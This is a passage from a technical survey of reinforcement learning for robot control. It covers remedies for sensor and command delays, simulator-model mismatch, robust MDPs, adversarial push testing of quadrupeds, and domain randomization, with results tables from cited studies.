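The most direct remedy is to give the policy the information it lacks. For a fixed delay of d steps, its input becomes

(s(t−d), a(t−d), …, a(t−1))

that is, the delayed reading followed by every command since. In the toy model, the original rule produced ever larger swings when commands acted one step late. Suppose the controller now adds the command still in transit to the measured lean before it applies the rule:

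uₜ = −1.2 × (xₜ + uₜ₋₁)

The lean now goes from 1 to 1, −0.2 and 0.04. The robot recovers exactly as it did without delay, only one step later.

The cost is a larger input. The walking policy for the Go1 robot receives 36 numbers other than its own past commands, and each command has 12. With a delay of d steps, the input has 36 + 12d numbers:

- 48 for one step, or 20 milliseconds
- 84 for four steps, or 80 milliseconds
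- 156 for ten steps, or 200 milliseconds

A network can easily handle 156 input numbers, but as the delay lengthens, the number of possible command sequences grows much faster than the input. Five possible commands give nearly ten million sequences of length ten, and training covers a tiny fraction of them. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Hopper, SAC with a list of commands had a return of 2,231 with a delay of five steps, close to its return without delay, but only 1,003 with ten steps and 299 with twenty.

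Wang and colleagues found that much of this difficulty lies in the critic, the network that estimates returns during training. The critic doesn't run on the robot, so it doesn't need to rely on delayed readings. By the time training uses a recorded episode, the late readings have arrived, and software can match each one to the time the sensor took it. The critic then learns from the true states, while the policy still learns to act on old ones.

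The table shows their results as percentages of SAC's performance without delay, averaged over delays of 4, 8 and 12 steps. Every method except plain SAC gives the critic the true states.

| Method | Fixed delay | Varying delay |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| True states for the critic only | 50.8 | 48.1 |
| Policy also receives recent commands | 75.9 | 77.0 |
| Policy has a recurrent memory | 27.8 | 27.0 |
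| Policy receives a predicted present state | 83.6 | 72.5 |
| Policy receives the predictor's internal features | 84.5 | 77.9 |

Giving the critic the true state raises performance from about 1 to 51 percent on its own, and adding recent commands to the policy's input raises it to 76 percent. When both networks receive the delayed reading and the recent commands, performance is only 39 percent. The critic's input is easy to change when training in a simulator, because the simulator already has the true state.

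### Memory and prediction

A recurrent network can replace the list of commands. At each step it combines the new reading and the last command with a stored summary of earlier readings and commands, so its input doesn't grow with the delay. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) rates recurrent policies as easier to scale than lists of commands but harder to train. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, recurrent policies scored 28 percent and lists 76 percent. A recurrent network has to learn which past commands matter, while a list supplies them directly. For delays of up to a dozen steps, the list is the better first choice.

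Recurrent memory may still be useful on cheap hardware that has faults besides delay. Weddington and colleagues point out that expensive walking robots often have a total delay shorter than one control step, so their builders can nearly ignore it. The cheaper Mini Pupper has a delay of about two control steps, and its readings are also noisy and incomplete. They conclude that a network without memory is not enough on its own for such a robot, and suggest networks that track time as a possible solution.

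Prediction uses the recent commands to estimate the present state, which the policy then treats as if it were a fresh reading. A learned model of the machine starts from the delayed reading, applies the oldest command since then, and repeats this for every later command. In the model with gravity, the calculation is

x(t) = e^(aT) x(t − T) + the effect of the commands since t − T

With a perfect model, this allows control even beyond the 0.5-second limit, but the formula also multiplies any error in the reading by e^(aT). For a = 2, that factor is 1.8 at a delay of 0.3 seconds, 2.7 at 0.5 and 7.4 at one second. Model errors add further error at each step. Lee and colleagues tested a version of SAC that predicts step by step in this way. On a simulated pendulum, it scored 926 with a delay of five steps, 714 with ten and 68 with twenty.

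In Wang and colleagues' tests, prediction did better than the list of commands when the delay was fixed (84 percent against 76) and worse when it varied (73 against 77). Prediction also did worse when the observations were large or the machine responded randomly. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so they don't establish a firm ranking, and both methods are worth trying.

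### Training with random delays

If the delay varies, the simplest remedy is to vary it in training. At the start of every episode, *QuadKAN* draws a delay for the joint readings between zero and a set maximum, which requires no change to the policy network. However, a delay that stays constant within an episode does not prepare the policy for jitter, so a designer whose robot communicates over a wireless link should also vary the delay during the episode.

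Ramstedt and colleagues give the policy the delayed reading, the current observation and action delays, and the last K commands, where K is the longest total delay. To measure the total delay, the robot labels each reading with the time stamp of the command it was carrying out. The computer finds that command in its own list and counts how many it has sent since. This works even if the robot's clock and the computer's clock disagree.

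Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic (DCAC) also makes better use of recorded data. SAC learns from old recordings, which contain commands that the current policy would no longer send. If the total delay is five steps, a command sent now cannot affect any reading during those steps. DCAC can therefore take a five-step recording, replace its commands with those of the current policy, and leave the readings and rewards unchanged, because the current policy could have produced the same results. It can then learn from five actual rewards in a row, whereas SAC uses one reward and an estimate of the rewards that follow.

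With delays drawn from the WiFi recordings, DCAC did clearly better than a version of SAC that received the same inputs. Only DCAC made real progress on HalfCheetah, and every algorithm failed on Ant. *Learning from Delay Distributions* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports further gains from a method that uses the distribution of the delays.

Engineers can also remove jitter by holding every message until it reaches a fixed age. If delays vary from 20 to 60 milliseconds, the policy then always receives readings that are 60 milliseconds old. This allows methods that need a fixed delay, but it makes every reading as late as the slowest one, and an aggressive controller may not tolerate that much delay. For lost commands, Alves Neto mentions sequence-based control. The controller sends a short series of future commands in every message, so the robot still has one to execute if the next message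 is lost.

### Treating equivalent histories as one

A long list of commands contains many distinctions that do not matter. Lee and colleagues give the example of a point that moves along a line by the amount of each command, plus some noise. If the reading is one step old, a reading of −0.2 followed by a command of 0.3 puts the point at about 0.1, and so does a reading of 0 followed by a command of 0.1. The belief, or probability distribution over the present state, is the same in both cases, so the policy can respond in the same way.

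BPQL, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to the critic. It estimates values in terms of the original states instead of the much larger set of readings and command lists. Lee and colleagues' method, D²HPG, extends it to the policy in three steps:

1. Software realigns the recorded data so that each command stands next to the state in which it took effect.
2. The algorithm uses this data to train a policy and a critic for a machine without delay.
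3. It trains the delayed policy to match the average and the spread of the undelayed policy's commands, while BPQL continues to train the delayed policy as well.

The undelayed policy gives the delayed policy a simpler problem to learn from. It never runs on the machine, because it would need readings that have not yet arrived.

With a delay of ten steps, D²HPG had a higher return than BPQL on all six tasks, but by less than 7 percent on most. A third method, VDPO, did better than both on Ant and Walker2d. With a delay of twenty steps, D²HPG had the highest return on every task, and its advantage over BPQL on HalfCheetah grew from 7 to 43 percent, so it is most useful for long delays.

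D²HPG's simplification is exact only if the machine responds to commands without randomness. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of randomness by adding noise to the commands, with the delay still at ten steps. They report the share of its noise-free return that each method kept. Multiplying that share by the noise-free return gives each method's return with noise, which is more useful for comparing them. The comparison here uses noise with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the largest command.

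| Task | BPQL, no noise | D²HPG, no noise | BPQL, 10 percent noise | D²HPG, 10 percent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2825 | 3011 | 1950 | 2350 |
| HalfCheetah | 4267 | 4551 | 3200 | 2960 |
| Hopper | 2045 | 2375 | 1720 | 1610 |
| Humanoid | 2890 | 2996 | 2570 | 2520 |

D²HPG still leads on all four tasks with 5 percent noise, but BPQL leads on three of them with 10 percent, although the differences on Hopper and Humanoid are smaller than the variation between training runs. D²HPG's added complexity may therefore bring no benefit on a machine with imprecise motors. The tests used only fixed delays.

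### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy is to shorten the delay, since every other method has to work around information the policy lacks. Using a smaller network, a faster connection or hardware next to the motors to run the policy may be enough. Anokhin, Rishav and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that computing a network's neurons in parallel sped it up by 6 to 350 percent on standard hardware, so designers have to measure the gain for each network.

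For a short, fixed delay that remains, Alves Neto recommends a list of recent commands or a simple recurrent policy, and Wang and colleagues' results favour the list. For a long, constant delay, he recommends prediction, and BPQL and D²HPG are now strong alternatives. For an unpredictable delay, he recommends training with random delays and some form of memory. Designers can combine these methods, and training the critic on true states works with most of them. They should then repeat the delay sweep, because a policy trained for a delay of exactly 60 milliseconds may do worse at 20.

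### The Minitaur

Tan and colleagues' work on the Minitaur shows how much a simple model of delay can achieve on a real robot. Their first simulator had no delay in commands or sensor readings. Policies that walked well in it often oscillated on the robot and then fell. The measured delay was 15 to 19 milliseconds and the policy ran 150 to 200 times a second, so its readings were two to four steps old.

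To simulate delay, the researchers stored past observations in the simulator and gave the policy a mixture of the two whose ages were closest to the chosen delay. They varied the delay from 0 to 40 milliseconds between episodes. They also varied the length of the control step, because the robot's computer did not keep exact time, and replaced the simulator's motor model.

They then compared three groups of trotting policies. The first group was trained in the original simulator, the second in the original simulator with random pushes, and the third in the improved simulator with the same pushes. The best policies from each group did well in simulation, but only those from the improved simulator did about as well on the robot. Random pushes did not make up for the original simulator's missing delay and inaccurate motor model.

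This comparison changed the motor model and the delay together. Tan and colleagues state that policies failed on the robot if either improvement was missing, but they give no separate figures. The trotting policy that worked best received only four numbers, the trunk's tilt and turning rate about two axes, and no past commands. Including the delay in training was enough for a delay this short.

The same approach failed on a robot with more complicated motors. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) describes a four-legged robot whose motors drive the joints through springs, so their response time depends on the size of the movement. The researchers spent more than a week adjusting delays, damping and friction in a hand-built motor model. The resulting policy shook the robot's legs violently and fell before completing a step. A policy trained with ideal motors and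 no delay failed in the same way. The policy that walked had trained with a motor model learned from recordings of the real motors, and this model included the delays without anyone having to specify them.

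## Testing with changed dynamics and outside forces

The quadruped with springs in its joints fell because its simulator modeled the motors incorrectly. This is model mismatch, a difference between the dynamics in training and in use. Unlike sensor errors and delay, which change what the policy receives, a mismatch changes how the machine responds, even if every reading is correct and every command arrives on time.

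### Where simulators go wrong

Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, trace simulator errors to three causes: physical effects that the simulator leaves out, wrong values for the parameters it includes, and the approximations needed to advance the physics in small time steps. On a robot, the errors typically concern these properties:

| Property | What the simulator may get wrong | Possible effect |
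|---|---|---|
| Mass | A payload or cables missing from the model | The trunk sags or leans |
| Friction | A slippery floor, a stiff joint | A foot slides, or a joint ignores a small command |
| Motor strength | Torque lost to heat or a low battery | The motor reaches its limit early |
| Contact | How hard and how long a foot presses on landing | The robot bounces or lands late |
| Flexibility | Links and belts that bend or stretch | Vibration, misplaced feet |
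| Wear | Loose gears, a joint that no longer moves freely | Jerky or incomplete motion |

A tester can imitate a wrong parameter value by changing a number in the simulator. An effect the simulator leaves out is harder to imitate, because there is no number to change. A simulator with perfectly rigid legs, for example, has no parameter for bending. A sweep over every available parameter can therefore miss the error that matters most. Sometimes a rough substitute is possible. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) restricts a joint's range of motion to represent a degraded or partly locked joint.

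### How a policy comes to depend on the errors

Training searches for the behaviour with the highest simulated return, and some behaviours score well only because of simulator errors. Suppose a designer tries 1,000 gaits whose real returns average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the simulator adds an independent error to each return, with the same standard deviation. The gait with the best simulated return will score about 146 in simulation but only about 123 on the real machine. Reinforcement learning can do worse, because it repeatedly adjusts the gait toward movements whose return the simulator overestimates.

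Muratore and colleagues mention simulated agents that gained an advantage by exploiting their physics engine. Simulators also often underestimate joint friction, so a policy trained in one may send commands that are too weak to move the real joint. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) extends the concern to simulators that are themselves neural networks, whose errors an optimizer can also exploit.

How much this matters depends on the task. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that training in simulation works less well for hammering a nail than for walking. The robotics company Figure said that its humanoid walked in the real world after training in simulation, without further changes to its controller. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, explains that "the floor doesn't do anything." A hard floor stays the same when the robot steps on it, and a few numbers, such as slope and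 friction, describe it well enough. A hammer shifts in the hand at every blow, and its motion depends on forces at several points of contact. Physics engines differ most in how they model contact and friction, which Muratore and colleagues consider decisive for manipulation. Walking transfers less easily from simulation to sand or a mattress, because the ground moves.

A simple machine can have the same problem. Xu and Tran's simplified pendulum model left out friction and some rotational inertia, and treated the motion as linear. Besides the runs on the real cart, they simulated 80,979 starting conditions for 40 seconds each. They counted a run as stable if the pendulum ended nearly upright and the cart stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre of its track.

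| Model used in training | Model used in the test | Stable runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified | Simplified | 33 percent |
| Simplified | Detailed | 20 percent |
| Detailed | Detailed | 57 percent |

The policy trained on the simplified model stabilized the system from about two fifths fewer starting conditions when only the model changed. The absolute percentages mean little because Xu and Tran added new starting conditions around those that had already worked, but the three rows can be compared because they use the same ones. Xu and Tran suspect that the drop came from the cart friction missing from the simplified model, but they didn't test this by training a policy with only that friction restored.

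On the real cart, the policy trained on the detailed model recovered from taps that tilted the pendulum by up to about 14 degrees, although its training episodes had ended at 11.5 degrees. It recovered more slowly from clockwise taps than from counterclockwise ones. The pendulum is symmetrical, so the difference probably comes from the network. A push test should therefore cover both directions, even on a symmetrical machine.

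### Robust Markov decision processes

The robust Markov decision process gives an exact meaning to the worst case over possible dynamics. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, set out its theory in 2005. Where an ordinary process has one set of transition probabilities, the robust version has an uncertainty set U(s, a) of candidates for each state and action. An imaginary opponent, known in this literature as nature, picks the worst candidate. The best value that a policy can guarantee satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

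V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of E[ r + γV(s′) ], with s′ drawn from P

Suppose a robot must choose between a fast step, with a reward of 10, and a careful step, with a reward of 4. It doesn't know whether the floor is dry or wet. Let the value of being upright afterwards be 100, the value of having fallen 0, and γ = 0.9. If a fast step on a dry floor keeps the robot upright 95 percent of the time, its value is 10 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 100 = 95.5. The same calculation gives the other values:

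| Action | Upright if dry | Upright if wet | Value if dry | Value if wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast step | 95 percent | 60 percent | 95.5 | 64 |
| Careful step | 98 percent | 90 percent | 92.2 | 85 |

An ordinary update that assumes a dry floor picks the fast step. The robust update takes the lower value in each row, which is 64 for the fast step and 85 for the careful step. It then picks the careful step because its value is higher, and assigns the state a value of 85. An algorithm repeats this update for every state until the values settle.

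The equation takes a new minimum at every state, as though the floor could change from one step to the next. This assumption, called rectangularity, lets the algorithm treat each state separately. In the version used here, the opponent also chooses separately for each action. Rectangularity is too pessimistic when one physical quantity governs many states.

Suppose the robot has to climb a ramp and then slide its feet over a rubber mat, on the same soles. With low friction, it gets up the ramp 60 percent of the time and always crosses the mat. With high friction, it always gets up the ramp but trips on the mat 40 percent of the time. Either way, it finishes 60 percent of the time. The rectangular calculation combines low friction on the ramp with high friction on the mat, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent. If finishing is worth 100 and a safe detour is worth 50, the robust policy takes the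 detour, although the direct route is worth 60 on average at either level of friction. The gap grows with the number of such obstacles.

The rectangularity assumption is reasonable for a floor with scattered patches of ice, but not for a payload whose mass stays constant. Without it, finding the best policy is much harder in general. Testing a finished policy is easier, because it can be run on a grid of masses, each held fixed throughout an episode, without the assumption.

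### Sweeps and searches over parameters

A sweep should continue past the training range in both directions. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a pendulum 30 percent lighter than its model triggered a safety filter more often than one 30 percent heavier.

*SOMA* (2026) describes a test of a box-moving quadruped that included loads heavier than those used in training. The robot trained with boxes of 6 to 10 kilograms with sides of 0.35 to 0.45 metres, and the test covered 125 combinations of size and mass in 72,740 simulated episodes. With a 12-kilogram load, the robot succeeded 90.3 percent of the time with boxes of medium proportions, 90.0 percent with wide ones and 82 percent with tall, narrow ones, which tip easily. The extra weight alone was not the main difficulty, and a test that varied only the mass of a medium or wide box would have missed the weaker result.

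*CARO* (2026) reports a larger change in mass. Its simulated quadruped had to cover 10 metres in 15 seconds without falling, on five terrains and with five trunk masses. CARO, the controller that the paper introduces, succeeded in 88.6 percent of runs over all 25 combinations. At three times the normal trunk mass, the results were:

| Controller | Success at triple trunk mass |
|---|---|
| CARO | 64.5 percent |
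| RMA, which infers changes from recent motion | 36.4 percent |
| RL2AC | 0.2 percent |
| Plain policy | 0 percent |

RMA earned slightly more reward per step than CARO and followed the requested speed slightly better, but it failed far more often under the heaviest load. A tester who looked only at reward and speed tracking would have preferred RMA.

A payload's position matters as much as its weight. In *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026), a Unitree Go2 quadruped walks along a narrow beam with sandbags stacked on its left side. The simulated tests include payloads above the 8-kilogram training limit, which is marked on the graph. Each point on the graph comes from 192 trials, so a success rate near 50 percent has an uncertainty of about ±7 percentage points. The payload stated for the real robot excludes the basket, which weighs another 0.76 kilograms.

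A worst-case search tests parameter values between the points of a grid such as those in RRLS. It starts from the cell with the lowest return, tries nearby values, and moves to whichever gives the lowest return. It should start from several cells, because the return may have more than one low point. The permitted region must exclude physically impossible combinations, such as a mass that triples while the inertia stays the same.

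The simulator itself causes some of the failures found this way. Muratore and colleagues warn that very low masses can make the equations hard to solve numerically. If a failure disappears when the tester halves the simulator's time step, it was probably a numerical artifact. It also helps to run the policy in a second physics engine, since engines can give noticeably different results even for rigid bodies.

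### Pushes and payloads

The effect of a push depends on its force and how long it lasts. A force F that lasts t seconds changes the speed of a free body of mass m by Ft/m. For a 15-kilogram robot, 150 newtons for 0.1 seconds and 15 newtons for 1 second both give a change of 1 metre per second. The short push is much harder to withstand, because it ends before the robot can place a foot.

A steady force requires a different response than a brief push does. If 80 newtons push sideways on the same 15 kg robot at a height of 0.3 metres, the point where the floor supports it has to shift by 80 × 0.3 / (15 × 9.8) = 0.16 metres to prevent tipping. If the robot's feet are only 0.13 metres from its midline, it has to widen its stance or lean into the force. Training with only brief pushes does little to teach a policy either response.

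*Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports survival for three controllers under steady forces in simulation, with 3,072 starts in total. The first controller estimates the outside force from the robot's own readings, the second is a policy trained with domain randomization, and the third is a comparison method that the paper calls IA.

| Controller | Forward or back, 80 N | Sideways, 60 N | Up or down, 80 N | Mean |
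|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force estimate | 100 percent | 100 percent | 83.8 percent | 94.6 percent |
| Domain randomization | 94.7 percent | 44.0 percent | 66.1 percent | 68.3 percent |
| IA | 52.3 percent | 84.8 percent | 69.0 percent | 68.7 percent |

The last two have almost the same mean but opposite weaknesses, so a test in one direction would give the wrong ranking for someone who cares about the other. A reference policy with privileged information survived 84.1 percent of the vertical tests, hardly more than the controller with the estimate, so a more accurate estimate would improve survival in those tests very little.

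Push tests commonly use eight directions. *HAFO* (2025) applies both steady and one-second forces to a simulated humanoid in eight horizontal directions, increasing them until it loses its balance. *LocoWM* (2026) presents similar results as a map, where the angle gives the direction of the force, the distance from the centre gives its size, and a contour marks where success drops to 50 percent. A dent in the contour shows a direction in which the robot withstands less force.

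A downward force is only a partial substitute for a payload, because a payload also adds inertia and can shift the centre of mass. The force-estimating controller carried a real load of about 83 newtons, above the 70-newton limit of its training range, but this was a single demonstration.

### Moving the tests to hardware

Hardware trials should begin with the undisturbed task, with the robot in a harness. The tester then adds known payloads, small at first, and restricts joints in software before risking a test with a damaged joint. Pushes come last, starting with the weakest. The results of each stage should match the simulation before the next stage begins. If the robot sways more than its simulated copy with a load of 2 kilograms, the mismatch will probably be worse with 6 kilograms.

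*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) describes testing a real two-legged robot on a course of about 100 metres, with tiles, wood, door frames and narrow corridors. Some of the robot's joints move through closed loops of linkages. A policy trained on a simplified model without those loops kept its balance poorly, often hit its joint limits and did not finish. Adding the loops to the simulator let a policy finish in about 6 minutes, and one also trained against an opponent took 3.1 minutes. The shorter time is weaker evidence of robustness than finishing the course, since a faster robot isn't necessarily harder to knock over.

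### A search for failures on a real quadruped

Fixed tests can miss weaknesses that depend on timing. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained opponents to find such weaknesses in two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One was a simple policy without terrain sensing. The other was a widely admired policy that had controlled the robot in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in tunnels and caves, and rarely failed outdoors.

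The opponent was a neural network trained with PPO. It lost a point for every step that the robot survived, and earned smaller rewards for tilting the trunk, shaking it and overloading the motors. A further term kept the attack smooth, because jumping between extremes is unrealistic. When the researchers instead rewarded the opponent for lowering the policy's return, it made the robot walk badly but not fall. Most standard attacks also target the return.

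Against the simple policy, the opponent could push the trunk with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Four conventional tests with the same limit, including random pushes and short impacts, caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the trained opponent made the robot fall every time. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, each given a joystick and five minutes, only three made the robot fall. Those three took an average of between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds, compared with 1.38 seconds for an opponent with similar restrictions.

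The competition policy faced milder disturbances of several kinds:

| What the opponent changed | Limit |
|---|---|
| Requested speed | ±0.5 m/s, and ±0.5 rad/s for turning |
| Measured orientation of the trunk | ±3 degrees |
| Outside force on the feet | ±15 newtons |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its limit per 20-millisecond step. No single kind of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did.

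Shi and colleagues then ran the attack on the real robot on flat ground, using only false orientation readings and changed speed requests. As in simulation, the robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees and stayed up when they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees. An operator stopped the robot before it hit the floor. The robot's orientation estimate had errors of almost 3 degrees during ordinary indoor walking, so the size of the attack's errors was realistic, but errors with the same timing are much less likely to occur by chance.

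The retraining continued the policy's original training, but with a probability of 5 percent the opponent replaced the random disturbances. This time the opponent could use all three kinds of disturbance. A newly trained opponent then failed to topple the robot, in simulation or in reality, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The retrained policy also kept the robot balanced on a wet whiteboard and a mattress, where the original policy quickly lost balance. In simulation, retraining changed the average error in following the requested speed by less than 0.01 metres per second on each of four terrains.

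The failed second attack doesn't prove that the weakness is gone. In Shi and colleagues' experiment with the simple policy, retraining against pushes toward one side produced a policy that failed against a new opponent allowed to push toward the other. Each search also tends to settle on one strategy, so a tester should vary the opponent's reward as well as its seed. The hardware tests were demonstrations and didn't measure failure rates. The researchers also didn't attack the policy's 208 terrain-height readings, so they may have missed further weaknesses.

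To measure a safety margin, the tester can also train an opponent that works at many force limits, then lower the limit until the robot survives. By this measure, a policy trained with random pushes was more robust than one trained without them, and retraining against the opponent made it more robust still. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies selective adversarial training to humanoid robots.

### Learned and model-based control under the same mismatch

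Controllers that don't use neural networks can have the same weakness. Under the same limits, Shi and colleagues also toppled a simulated quadruped that used model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short sequence of commands with an explicit model of the machine. Many comparisons of how well learned and model-based controllers tolerate mismatch are unfair. For example, *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a learned controller that adapts to each drone with an MPC controller that keeps using an incorrect model. The learned controller's better results may come from adapting, which model-based controllers can also do.

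Tuning can also change how controllers rank. Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, tried twelve settings for each of four conventional drone controllers. One controller moved from last place to first, although its lead in a second round depended on a wider search range for one setting.

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer comparison in simulation. They trained a PPO policy to fly a drone along curved paths and tuned a geometric controller, a formula with eight adjustable gains, for the same task. Both had the same objective, practice paths and information about the path ahead. The table gives average rewards out of 15 over 1,000 flights.

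| Test | PPO policy | Geometric controller |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 14.20 | 13.45 |
| Mass, inertia and thrust varied | 13.35 | 12.01 |
| Realistic motors, included in training or tuning | 13.05 | 12.60 |
| Realistic motors, left out of training or tuning | 2.94 | 12.71 |

In the second row, the drone's parameters varied over a 20 percent range around nominal, which neither controller had prepared for. The learned policy lost 6 percent of its reward and the geometric controller 11 percent. In the last row, the training simulator ignored the motors' response time and limits. The learned policy became almost useless on a drone that had them, while the geometric controller's reward hardly changed. The policy had probably learned sharp manoeuvres that only ideal motors can follow, whereas the geometric controller has only eight gains and so can't specialize as much. A learned controller that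 scores well in a parameter sweep can therefore still fail when it meets an effect that its simulator lacks.

Learning still pays when a conventional controller's model is bad enough. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, cite an earlier study of a pendulum on a cart. MPC was better when engineers could measure the parameters, but reinforcement learning overtook it once the model error passed a break-even point. Their own method estimates, before any training, whether learning could help. They simulate an MPC that ignores the disturbances, with cost c, and an ideal one that knows every disturbance in advance, with cost c*. The average of

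1 − c*/c

is the share of the cost that perfect knowledge would remove. If the costs are 50 and 48, the share is 4 percent, and training a policy to learn about the disturbances is hardly worth the effort. A large share is less conclusive, because some disturbances are random and no policy can predict them. Schulte and colleagues therefore also check whether the model's errors depend on the machine's state and commands, since a policy can learn only errors that follow a pattern.

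## Training on varied or adversarial dynamics

A policy trained in a single simulator can come to depend on that simulator's errors. The usual remedy is to train it in many different simulators, so that a strategy that works in only one earns little reward. The designer can draw the differences at random or let an opponent choose them.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization repeats four steps:

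1. The designer chooses which physical parameters to vary, such as mass, friction and motor strength, and sets a range for each.
2. At the start of every episode, the simulator draws a value for each parameter and keeps it until the episode ends.
3. The policy practises in a large number of these simulators.
4. A learning algorithm such as PPO updates the policy on all the episodes together, and the simulator draws new values.

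With ξ for the parameters and p for the distribution they come from, training looks for

maximize over π: E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p

Because this is an average, the shape of the distribution matters. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied the mass of a robot arm's links from a quarter of the normal value to four times it. They drew the masses on a logarithmic scale, which makes a link as likely to be lighter than normal as heavier. If every mass in the range had been equally likely, 80 percent of the draws would have been heavier than normal.

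Muratore and colleagues trace the practice of randomizing simulators to the 1990s, when Jakobi added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and then ran the resulting controller on a real robot. They recommend starting with the few parameters that matter most, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. They also explain why simulators usually draw new parameter values only between episodes. Resizing stacked blocks mid-episode, for example, would make them overlap or lose contact, so the stack would move for no physical reason. Random forces can change at every step because they don't cause this problem.

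The ranges used in training, like those used in testing, come from measurements. Each range has to cover both the uncertainty of the measurement and the variation expected in use. If an engineer measures the friction coefficient between a robot's foot and one floor as 0.8, give or take 0.1, a range of 0.7 to 0.9 covers only that floor. If the robot will also walk on floors with a coefficient of 0.5, the range needs to start at about 0.4, given the same uncertainty. System identification can estimate both a parameter's value and its uncertainty.

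Training on a range of simulated dynamics can fail if the range doesn't include the real machine's dynamics. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) reports a test of an older policy that turned a block to requested orientations. The policy averaged 18.8 turns in a row when its developers first tested it. After both the hand and the simulator had changed, they tested the same policy again without retuning the ranges, and it averaged only 4.0.

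Training on too wide a range of dynamics makes the policy overly cautious. In the earlier example of two gaits, training picks the cautious gait when enough of the sampled ground is slippery, even if the real robot will walk only on dry floors. In the extreme case, the policy learns to stand still, as it did in *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), where the reward penalized joint movement. They solved this by starting with very small penalties and gradually raising them, and they also gradually increased the variation in mass, friction and motor strength. If the ranges are too wide, the policy may succeed too rarely to learn anything.

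### Three early demonstrations on hardware

Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck to within 7 centimetres of a target. They varied 95 parameters, including masses, friction, table height and sensor noise, and compared four policies:

| Policy | Success in randomized simulators | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization, no memory | 51 percent | 0 percent | 10 |
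| Randomization, no memory | 83 percent | 67 percent | 12 |
| Randomization, last 8 states and actions | 87 percent | 70 percent | 20 |
| Randomization, recurrent memory | 91 percent | 89 percent | 28 |

The policy trained without randomization never succeeded on the real arm. The benefit of memory is less certain. The best policy beat the one without memory by 22 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 15 points because there were few trials. Memory could plausibly help, since it lets a policy infer the friction from how the puck has moved so far.

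Peng and colleagues then retrained the best policy several times, each time holding one parameter fixed. Success on the real arm fell from 89 percent to 64 percent with link mass fixed and to 48 percent with puck friction fixed. It fell most with a fixed control step (to 29 percent) and without sensor noise (to 25 percent), even though the timing variation had lengthened a 40-millisecond step by only 1 to 8 milliseconds on average. A designer who can vary only a few parameters should therefore consider timing and noise before mass.

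Setting dozens of ranges manually takes a lot of work, and OpenAI's team automated it. Their program starts with a single simulator calibrated to the real robot hand. It then repeatedly picks one parameter, sets it to the edge of its current range, draws the others from their ranges and tests the policy. The program moves that edge outward if the average result is above an upper threshold and inward if it is below a lower one.

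On the block task, two policies trained for about 14 days with the same settings provide the fairest comparison. In ten trials each on the real hand, the policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successes in a row and the one with manual ranges averaged 2.7. For the Rubik's cube, the corresponding averages were 3.8 and 1.8 successful moves. The best cube policy averaged 26.8 moves and completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in two of ten trials. It had trained for months on more computers, so its lead reflects the extra training as well as the wider ranges.

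Widening the ranges gradually also made learning faster. When the team trained new policies with fixed ranges from the start, wider ranges took longer to learn. However, the method widens whichever ranges the policy can tolerate, without checking whether the real machine falls within them.

Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) lets a walking robot adjust its gait to its situation instead of using one compromise gait for all conditions. During training, the policy receives an eight-number summary of 17 properties of the simulated robot and ground, such as payload, friction and the strength of each motor. A real robot cannot measure most of these properties, so Kumar and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the summary from the last half second of states and commands. They trained this network while the robot walked using the network's own estimates. These were poor at first, so the training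 data included stumbles as well as smooth walking.

They tested RMA in simulations where the parameters changed about once a second:

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| RMA given the true summary | 76.2 percent |
| RMA with the estimated summary | 73.5 percent |
| Plain domain randomization | 62.4 percent |
| RMA with the estimator switched off | 52.1 percent |

The last row shows a risk of adaptation, which is that a policy that relies on an estimate can do worse than a plain one when the estimate is missing. The test ranges were only slightly wider than the training ranges, but on the real robot RMA carried 12 kilograms, twice the heaviest payload in training. The payload test used only five trials per method.

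All three results are now dated. RMA's policy took about a day to train, while in 2025 Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid policy in 15 minutes, also with randomized dynamics. In the *CARO* (2026) test with triple the trunk mass, the newer controller succeeded far more often than RMA. Plain domain randomization is still a common baseline for new methods, for example in *Taming the Adversary* (2026).

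### Training on the worst draws

An average can hide failures, so several methods give more weight to the draws in which the policy does badly. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, maximize the conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction q of draws:

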